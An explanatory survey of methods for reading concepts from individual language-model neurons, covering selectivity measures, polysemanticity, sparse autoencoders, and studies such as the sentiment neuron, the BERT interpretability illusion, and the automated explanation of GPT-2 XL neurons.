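# Reading Concepts from Individual Neurons in Language Models: Methods, Findings and Limits

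## What it means to read a neuron

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the model's billions of internal numbers without labeling any of them. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of such a network do. One of its oldest techniques is to study the network's smallest working parts, its neurons, one at a time. A researcher shows the model many texts, records how strongly a neuron responds to each, and names the neuron after what the texts with the strongest responses have in common, such as "French" or "currency".

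*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work from the mid-2010s in which researchers examined individual neurons in earlier neural networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Much of the field has since moved to reading a second model trained on the first. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) attributes this move to three problems with reading neurons directly, namely that a single neuron can mix several meanings, lists of neurons came without a stated threshold, and readings did not carry over from one study to the next. Wilam also thinks the move gave up some advantages of direct reading, which needs no second trained model, lets researchers remove the model's own neurons and watch the effect, and lets anyone repeat the reading on other texts or at another stage of training.

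### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each one. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the model's layers take turns adding to it. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") then processes every position separately. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

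$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}, \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus every layer's contribution. A model that writes text turns this final vector into a score for each possible next token.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block. The block takes in the vector $x$ at one position and computes from it a wider set of numbers, typically four times as many, according to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron. In the simple kind of block, neuron $j$ computes

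$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Here $w_j$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sum $w_j \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in the direction that the neuron detects. The neuron then adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream, where $v_j$ is a vector of output weights. A researcher who records only the activation therefore learns about what the neuron detects, but not what it writes to the residual stream.

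There is reason to hope that single neurons are meaningful, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This sets neurons apart from the other directions in their activation space. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the residual stream, where no such operation singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any direction.

Most recent open models use a gated kind of neuron. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with gated "SwiGLU" layers. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, a gate $g_j$ and a value $u_j$, and multiplies what they produce. In the form that Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, use, it is

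$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Swish behaves much like ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. If the gate's sum is 3, Swish gives 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 when the value's sum is 2 and −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate's sum is −5, Swish gives −0.03, and the activation is close to zero unless the value's sum is very large, whether positive or negative.

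Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, which suits a ReLU neuron. But a gated neuron can be as active at −5.7 as at 5.7, so its negative activations also matter for reading it. Its positive and negative sides, called poles, may respond to different things. Which pole is positive is an accident of training, because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, flipping the signs of both the value weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

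### A reading, step by step

Wilam reduces a neuron reading to a set of inputs and a rule that turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. In practice, producing a reading involves several decisions.

The researcher starts with a concept that is definite enough to label. "Currency" works if someone decides whether the shop name "Dollar General" counts. The distinctions can be fine. For example, *ExpertLens* (2025) adopts a method that can distinguish neurons for apple the fruit from neurons for Apple the company.

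The next step is to collect texts, some with the concept and some without. The two sets should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. If the currency texts all come from the financial press and the others from novels, the neurons at the top of the list may respond to financial journalism rather than to currency. Researchers usually either write a handful of templates, which fix every other property of the text at an arbitrary value, or sample real passages, which leave those properties uncontrolled. Wilam finds templates too rigid and real passages too loose.

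Recording activations is simple. The researcher runs each text through the unmodified model and stores every neuron's activation. The only real choice is which token to record. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the last token of each sentence, while Wilam, who studies programming constructs, uses the first token of the construct. Recording only the last token would miss a neuron that fires on a dollar sign but is inactive by the full stop.

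Next the researcher ranks the neurons by selectivity, that is, by how much more each one responds to text with the concept than to text without it. The plainest measure is the difference of means, which *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) gives as the definition of selectivity:

$$d_j = \text{mean of } a_j \text{ over texts with the concept} \;-\; \text{mean of } a_j \text{ over texts without it}.$$

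Suppose a neuron's activations are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 on three texts that mention money, and 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 on three that do not. The means are 1.27 and 0.10, so the difference is 1.17. Whether that is large depends on the neuron, because some neurons vary by tenths and others by tens. One extreme text can also dominate the result. If the 2.0 were 20, the difference would be 7.17.

The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the activations. It is the chance that a randomly drawn text with the concept scores above a randomly drawn text without it. The example has nine such pairs. The texts at 2.0 and 1.5 each score above all three texts without the concept, and the text at 0.3 scores above two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Changing the 2.0 to 20 would leave it the same. A value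 of 0.5 means the neuron does not separate the two sets, and a value near 0 means it separates them well in the negative direction. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, therefore scores a neuron whose activations are mostly negative by one minus its AUROC.

A neuron can rank high by chance. With ten texts in each set, there are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty score highest, and only one gives a perfect AUROC. In a model with 300,000 neurons, one or two that have nothing to do with the concept should therefore get a perfect score. Larger sets, a fresh set of texts for checking the top-ranked neurons, and a control with a meaningless concept help guard against this. The protein study included such a control, scoring its neurons again on randomly chosen tokens.

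Researchers usually name a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most, but those texts can also fit a name that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this problem with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, which are all animals as well as pets, so those three images support "animal neuron" and "pet neuron" equally well. Only the images that don't activate the neuron can rule out "animal neuron". Intersection over union takes both kinds of image into account. It is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

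### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case comes from a recurrent network, a type that transformers have since displaced. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a fixed-size memory from each character to the next. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained one with 4,096 memory units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. The "neuron" in this case is one of the memory units. It has no exact counterpart in a transformer's MLP block, because its value persists as the network reads on.

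The three researchers found the sentiment neuron by chance while testing how well the network's memory summarised a text. They ran labelled reviews through the network, took the 4,096 values in its memory at the end of each one, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier was trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that it used surprisingly few units, and that one of them predicted sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, the distribution of this unit's values has two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier with all 4,096.

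Radford and colleagues then had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1 throughout. The network wrote enthusiastic reviews at 1 ("Best hammock ever!") and mostly complaints at −1, though one of the printed samples at −1 opens with "Great little item" before turning negative. The researchers suggest that such lapses may occur because the training data has over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. They printed a page of samples but did not report how often the method worked.

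They also drew a stronger conclusion, that almost all the network's information about sentiment sits in this one number, but it did not hold up well. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose from 91.76% to 91.87% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews. The unit alone reached 88.52% on the Treebank. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron. So the unit was real (they found one in their own copy of the network too, with its sign reversed), but plenty of information about sentiment lay elsewhere. Their test left the language model intact, so it doesn't show how the network would write without the unit.

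Donnelly and Roegiest also found that accuracy can depend on where in the text the units are read. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the Treebank sentences, the accuracy of the classifier that read all the units at the end of the text dropped from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that averaged each unit over the whole text was slightly less accurate on the original sentences, but the extra word barely affected it.

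Later work on transformers has mostly found sentiment in directions in activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of models, one direction captures most of the sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Intervening on that direction also changed the models' behavior.

### Four claims behind one name

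A name like "sentiment neuron" can stand for claims of different strength. It may mean that the neuron responds to the concept, that it responds to little else, that the model uses its response to produce output, or that nothing else in the model encodes the concept. Evidence for one of these claims is seldom evidence for the others. Researchers have four main tools for testing them.

Recording is the procedure described above. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a model's activations. The classifier that exposed the sentiment neuron was a probe. Probes can use a whole layer or only a few neurons, and using only a few is called sparse probing. Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average, to see how the output changes. Steering means raising or lowering chosen activations to push the output in some direction, as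 Radford and colleagues did. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that jointly produce a specified behaviour. Circuit analysis tries to find a circuit and check it by intervening on its parts.

| Claim | Recording | Probing | Ablation and steering | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds to the concept | Yes, for texts like those shown | Yes, if the probe sees only this neuron | No | No |
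| It responds to little else | Partly, over a broad sample of ordinary text | No | Only through side effects on other outputs | No |
| The model uses it | No | No | Yes | Yes, along with the route |
| Nothing else carries the concept | Only as far as other single neurons go | Can refute it | Can cast doubt on it | Can refute it by finding another route |

Recording a neuron's activations cannot show how the model uses the neuron, because it leaves out what the neuron writes to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze describe some neurons that detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, and others that detect a direction and remove it. Two such neurons could have identical activations on every text yet push the model's output in opposite directions. Probes have the same limit, because the researcher adds the classifier and the model may not use the information it extracts.

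Steering can show that a neuron affects the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. Ablation tests this more directly, but zero is an unusual value for a neuron whose activation is normally around 3, so many researchers substitute its average activation. If ablation has no effect, the model may never have used the neuron, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

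The claim that nothing else carries the concept is the hardest to establish. A probe trained without the neuron can refute it, as happened with the sentiment neuron. If that probe fails, the other neurons may still carry the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot use. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a toy case in which the best linear readout recovers half of a signal's variance, however rare the signal is, while a slightly more complex readout recovers nearly all of it when the signal is rare. They also grade claims about what a network represents on a finer scale of six levels. The lowest requires only that some readout do better than a guess made without looking at the activations, and the highest requires an account that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

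Barez and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for a neuron that corresponds to "blue". Its activation should be large whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and changing it should shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. A small stimulus set is worst at testing whether the activation stays near zero for other words, even though that condition sounds the most routine.

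### Rare concepts and the base rate

A neuron that looks selective for currency can still fire mostly on other tokens. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of currency tokens and 1% of all other tokens, and currency tokens make up 0.1% of ordinary text. In a million tokens of that text, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 currency tokens and 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Someone who guessed "currency" whenever it fired would be right only about 8% of the time.

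Two measures of selectivity, the difference of means and the AUROC, do not depend on how common a concept is in the text. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of currency tokens and 1% of other tokens, and let its activation be 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not. The difference of means is 0.89 and the AUROC, counting ties as half a win, is 0.945, whether currency makes up a thousandth of the text or half of it. A typical stimulus set has 1,000 currency tokens and 1,000 others. On that set the neuron would fire 900 times on currency and 10 times on other tokens, so 99% of its firings would be on currency, a much higher share than in text where currency is rare.

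A neuron's precision is the share of its firings that fall on the concept, and its recall is the share of the concept's tokens that make it fire. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the neuron as the truth and the name as the prediction.) *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the curve behind AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other, and suggests plotting precision against recall instead. Average precision summarizes that plot in a single number, and both *Psychological Concept Neurons* and *ExpertLens* use it to pick their neurons. It only helps if the texts contain the concept about as rarely as real text does. On a set that is half currency, it would overstate the neuron's performance as much as AUROC does.

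Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a name fits a neuron by corrupting the concept's labels. They either deleted half of the labels at random or added random false ones until there were twice as many. A sound measure should drop in both cases. The difference of means dropped for only about 60% of the neurons when labels were missing, and AUROC dropped for 59% when labels were added. The measures that passed both tests were correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the area under the precision–recall curve, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The failures were mainly due to rare concepts. When false labels were added, nearly all the measures dropped for concepts present in more than a tenth of the inputs, but the failing measures barely changed for rare ones.

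The claim that the currency neuron responds to currency still holds, because currency is about 80 times as common among its firings as in text at large. But the neuron fires too often on other tokens to support the claim that it responds to little else. For currency to make up 90% of its firings, it would have to fire on one in 10,000 of the other tokens, and it now fires on one in 100. The 9,990 firings on other tokens are also worth investigating, since they could be scattered noise or a second concept.

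### Several concepts in one neuron

A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is the leading hypothesis about its cause. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Researchers disagree about how far real models use superposition.

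A small example, which Shi and colleagues take from earlier work on toy networks, shows how a network could store more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons represent three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). If only B is present, the neurons hold (−0.5, 0.87). Each concept is read back by multiplying the two neuron values by the matching numbers in its direction and adding the products. This gives −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C, and setting the negative numbers to zero leaves exactly B. The two neurons can therefore store all three concepts without loss, as long as the concepts appear one at a time. If A and B appear together, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three appear at once, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that from a text with none of them. The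 scheme is useful when concepts are rare, because rare concepts seldom appear together.

Neither of these neurons corresponds to a single concept. The first responds positively to A and negatively to both B and C, while the second responds to B and C with opposite signs. Yet polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition, because they can occur even when there are as many neurons as concepts. If two concepts' directions lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts. A concept spread across many neurons in this way would also leave no single neuron worth naming.

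The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most common attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second model, and researchers train it to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the vector from them. In the standard version, training minimises

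$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given token. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The resulting features often look cleaner than neurons, but they belong to the dictionary rather than the original model, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. The features also have no labels, so researchers again record activations, collect the texts that activate each feature most, and look for what those texts have in common.

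## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the text

Naming a neuron after its top texts assumes that a different collection of texts would give the same name. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this assumption can fail badly. BERT is a transformer that turns text into vectors for other programs to use, rather than generating text. The researchers ran several collections of sentences through it and read the sentences that activated neuron 221 most.

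Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top Wikipedia passages opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from online novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear name for the neuron, but the name would have been different for each collection.

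BERT places a special token at the start of every input, and programs often use that token's final vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues call each of the vector's 768 numbers a neuron, which is a looser use of the word than in an MLP block. These numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, so there is less reason to expect one of them to match a concept than there is for an MLP neuron.

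### The annotation experiment

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They picked 25 coordinates at random and took the ten sentences with the highest activations for each. They did the same for 33 random directions, scoring each sentence by a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates with arbitrary weights. As a control, they drew 29 sets of ten random sentences.

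Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. A pattern was any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences, such as a topic, a phrase or a length.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
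| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns did not carry over well from one collection to the next. After merging patterns that meant the same thing, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four collections. A coordinate with one stable meaning would have had 1. The breakdown covers only five to eight coordinates per collection, too few to show which collections differed most.

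Random directions did as well as the coordinates. If almost any direction through BERT's vectors yields a convincing pattern, finding one for a coordinate is no evidence that the coordinate is dedicated to a concept. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91% for the coordinates, 66% to 91% for the random directions, and 5% to 31% for the random sentences. These intervals are wide enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between coordinates and random directions, but both scored clearly higher than random sentences. MLP neurons might do better against the same control.

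### Why each collection gives a clear answer

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences farthest along any direction tend to have vectors close together, so they tend to resemble each other.

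To see how these two facts combine, suppose a coordinate is about 0.9 for questions about songs, 0.8 for sentences that open with a date, 0.7 for sentences about reaching into a pocket, and near zero for most others. Quora has many questions about songs and few sentences of the other two kinds, so its top ten sentences are all about songs. Wikipedia's top ten all open with a date, and the novels' top ten are all about reaching into a pocket.

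Pooling the collections would not fix this, because the top ten would then all be song questions, leaving out the other two groups. When the researchers compared the top-ten activations from pairs of collections in BERT, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, one collection's top ten all scored above the other's, so a pooled top ten would have excluded the lower collection.

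The researchers tested the second explanation by checking whether top sentences were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbors in the full space. They scored this from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004) and in the predicted direction. But both scores are low, so the researchers' conclusion that the patterns arise "primarily" from local clusters seems too strong.

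Outliers also contributed to the illusion. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was among the top ten for 56 coordinates, and the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of top-ten places. So the song questions at the top of neuron 221 may reflect Quora's unusual sentences more than the neuron itself. But the illusion remained when the researchers left out the most outlying 1% or even 10% of sentences.

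The third explanation is annotator error. The six annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set to 1.6.

Some coordinates did keep part of their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted each coordinate's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. By chance, a token's frequency would rise or fall steadily across the five groups 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of coordinate-token pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. The pairs that rose in all four made up 0.8%, far more than the 0.03% or so expected if the collections were unrelated. But the most consistent trends were for words like "can", "is" and "are", which seldom stand out when someone reads ten sentences looking for a theme.

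### What the strongest activations leave out

The top ten Quora sentences are 0.006% of the 164,246 in the collection. Even if the collection were perfectly representative, they would show only how a neuron behaves at one extreme of its range.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the images outside a neuron's strongest activations matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. Strong activations matter more than weak ones, since the top 100 are only 0.2% of the images. But a researcher who looked only at those 100 would miss the images that produce nearly all of a typical neuron's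 effect.

A neuron's weaker activations can also correspond to a different concept. In ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. Similarly, the names that *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automatically generated for image neurons fit the top 0.1% of images well but were only slightly related to many images in the top 1% and top 5%. Some of this change is unavoidable. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, even a perfect detector can show it only in the top 0.1%, and the rest of the top 1% must be images of something else. The change alone therefore doesn't prove that a neuron has a second meaning.

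A neuron's mid-range activations can matter in practice too. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates a model whose known bias is missing from the strongest examples but visible in the middling ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this by explaining several activation ranges of each image neuron separately. Language model research has the same weakness, including automatic methods in which a second model names a neuron from its top excerpts.

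### Bell curves along one neuron

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of separate ranges to language models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They propose that a neuron's activations for each concept form a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts sit at different places along the neuron's range. A neuron with several meanings would then still be readable, because its activation would indicate which meaning applied.

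They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The concepts were the labels of five text classification datasets, including the four news categories of AG-News, six emotions, and the 14 kinds of article in DBpedia. The neurons, like those in the BERT study, are coordinates of the residual stream. Most of the results come from the next-to-last layer.

In Llama, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, had activation curves within a 10% margin of a true bell curve. But the proposal also depends on how far apart the curves are, because curves in the same place can't distinguish concepts. The abstract describes "minimal overlap", but an appendix that compares the concepts two at a time often shows much more. In Llama, the activations for two concepts overlapped by more than half in 48% of comparisons on DBpedia, 56% on AG-News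 and 76% on the emotions. In GPT-2 the figures were 20%, 50% and 52%, and in BERT 8%, 28% and 26%.

The set-up also favored separation, at least in Llama. Haider and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model wrote the label, and kept only texts that Llama had classified correctly. The neurons may therefore partly reflect which word comes next rather than what the text is about.

The researchers then used the ranges to remove a concept from the model. For each selected neuron, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its activations on texts with the concept, and set the neuron to zero only when its activation fell between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. This range covers about 98.8% of a bell curve, so it also catches many activations from other concepts. Suppose a neuron's activations average 4 on sports texts and 6 on business texts, with a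 standard deviation of 1 for both. The neuron separates the two very well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but the sports range of 1.5 to 6.5 still includes 69% of the business activations.

The table compares this method with setting the same neurons to zero throughout. Both methods were applied to the neurons with the largest average activations on the target concept, ignoring sign, which made up 30% of the layer in Llama and 50% in GPT-2. Both removed the target concept about equally well, so the relevant comparison is how much accuracy the model lost on the other concepts.

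| Model and dataset | Accuracy lost on other concepts, whole neuron set to zero | Accuracy lost on other concepts, only the range set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, AG-News | 66.0 points | 48.4 points |
| Llama, emotions | 69.6 points | 59.4 points |
| Llama, DBpedia | 91.2 points | 66.3 points |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 15.5 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-2, emotions | 10.3 points | 4.4 points |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 15.4 points | 1.5 points |

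Working within the range did less damage in every row. In GPT-2 the result was fairly selective, but in Llama removing one emotion still cut accuracy on the others from about 82% to about 23%. BERT lost no accuracy on other concepts under either method.

The clearest benefit of removing ranges instead of whole neurons was that Llama kept more of its general ability. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 when the researchers removed whole neurons, but only to about 8 when they removed ranges. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by up to about two points with whole neurons and barely changed with ranges. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the curves still partly overlap and that their method cannot fully separate the concepts in a neuron.

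### Separation in neurons and in SAE features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to separate concepts by giving each one its own feature. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 do this, again counting coordinates of the residual stream as neurons.

Their measure compares the distributions of a neuron's activations for $k$ concepts, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Let $M$ be the average of these distributions and $H$ the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The separability score is

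$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The numerator is how much information one activation gives about which concept is present, if all the concepts are equally common. The denominator is how much is needed to identify the concept with certainty. Fereidouni and colleagues averaged the score over all the neurons in a layer, and did the same for the features of two SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. These are the results for Gemma.

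| Concepts | Neurons | 16,000 SAE features | 65,000 SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| AG-News categories (4) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| DBpedia article types (14) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of named entity (7) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

SAE features separated the concepts better on every dataset, and the larger SAE did better than the smaller one. Because of the square root, the scores make a neuron look more informative than it is. Picking one of four news categories takes two bits of information. A neuron with a score of 0.37 supplies about 0.27 bits, and a feature with a score of 0.71 supplies about one.

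One rule in the measure may favor the SAEs. A neuron or feature scores 1 whenever all its activations belong to a single concept. SAE features are off most of the time, so a feature that happened to fire on only a few texts, all about sport, would score 1 even if it had little to do with sport. A neuron that is active on every text can't score 1. The SAEs have their smallest advantage in the table on emotions, which shows that an SAE doesn't separate every set of concepts well.

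The separation did help remove concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues introduced a method that weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. If the target accounts for half of the probability at a given activation, the method halves that activation. On AG-News, accuracy fell more on the target concept than on the others on average, by 35 points with neurons and by 60 points with the larger SAE. Across models and datasets, representations with higher separability scores also allowed more selective removal with methods that only weaken some activations (a correlation of 0.77). Zeroing whole SAE features worked better than zeroing whole neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

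### Would a better name have covered all the texts?

All nine sentences that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote for neuron 221 contain a proper name, whether of a musician, a football club or a character in a novel. The neuron may therefore have responded to proper names all along, and the labels it was given may have been too narrow. But Wikipedia is full of names, so the nine sentences might contain them by chance, and this reading does not explain why sentences that open with dates scored above the rest. A broad enough label will always cover the top sentences, as "sentences in English" does here. As with the "pet neuron", the label also has to predict what leaves the neuron inactive.

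A test has to distinguish three possibilities. The neuron may respond to one broad concept. It may be truly polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, like an image neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Or it may not track any concept, in which case the patterns come from whichever group of similar sentences lies farthest along its direction in each collection.

New collections of text can help rule out the last possibility, that the neuron tracks no concept. A researcher would choose a name, or a list of names, using some collections and then use it to predict activations in an unseen one, including weak and moderate activations. The predictions should hold if one broad name fits the neuron or if the list of separate concepts is complete. If the neuron tracks no concept, each new collection should bring a pattern that no earlier name predicted.

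Editing sentences can test whether a neuron responds to one broad concept or several. If neuron 221 responds to proper names, replacing "Eric Clapton" with "a singer" should lower its activation, and so should removing the names from the Wikipedia and novel sentences. If it has separate meanings, the edits that lower its activation should differ between texts. Removing the date from a Wikipedia sentence would lower it, while removing the names might change little.

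Finding separate activation ranges is weaker evidence. Neuron 140 in the image classifier that Oikarinen and Weng studied responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, but it is still mostly a bird neuron. Neuron 136 has separate ranges for skiing and for dog-like animals, which have no obvious concept in common. Someone still has to judge whether the subjects of the ranges belong together, because the shape of the curves doesn't show this.

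Giving a neuron several names does not settle what it means either. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to group each neuron's top texts by meaning, then write and score a name for each group. It found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts depend partly on how finely the method divides the texts, and they come only from strongly activating texts. A longer list of names also has more chances to fit. To show that several meanings describe a neuron better than one, the list would have to beat the best single name on the same unseen texts by more than its extra length would explain.

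Intervening on the neuron could in principle also help, since a neuron with one meaning should affect the output consistently, but the effect of a single neuron may be too small to measure. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports finding no task on which changing one neuron altered the model's behavior.

The results for random directions are the strongest evidence against the idea that neuron 221 only needs a better name. A random mixture of 768 coordinates is unlikely to represent one broad concept, yet random directions gave clear patterns as often as individual coordinates did. Most of the patterns therefore probably came from groups of similar sentences in the collections, although steady trends for a few common words show that some coordinates also carry a meaning of their own.

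## Explaining all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL

Reading top texts by hand, as in the BERT study, is feasible for a few dozen neurons. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 MLP neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. An expert who later described neurons in another model took 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace one person would need about nine working years to read them all. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain every neuron. It also scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, and much of the later work on automatic explanation uses some version of that score.

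### Explain, predict, score

The method explains the neurons of a subject model, here GPT-2 XL. An explainer model writes an explanation of a neuron, and a simulator model uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

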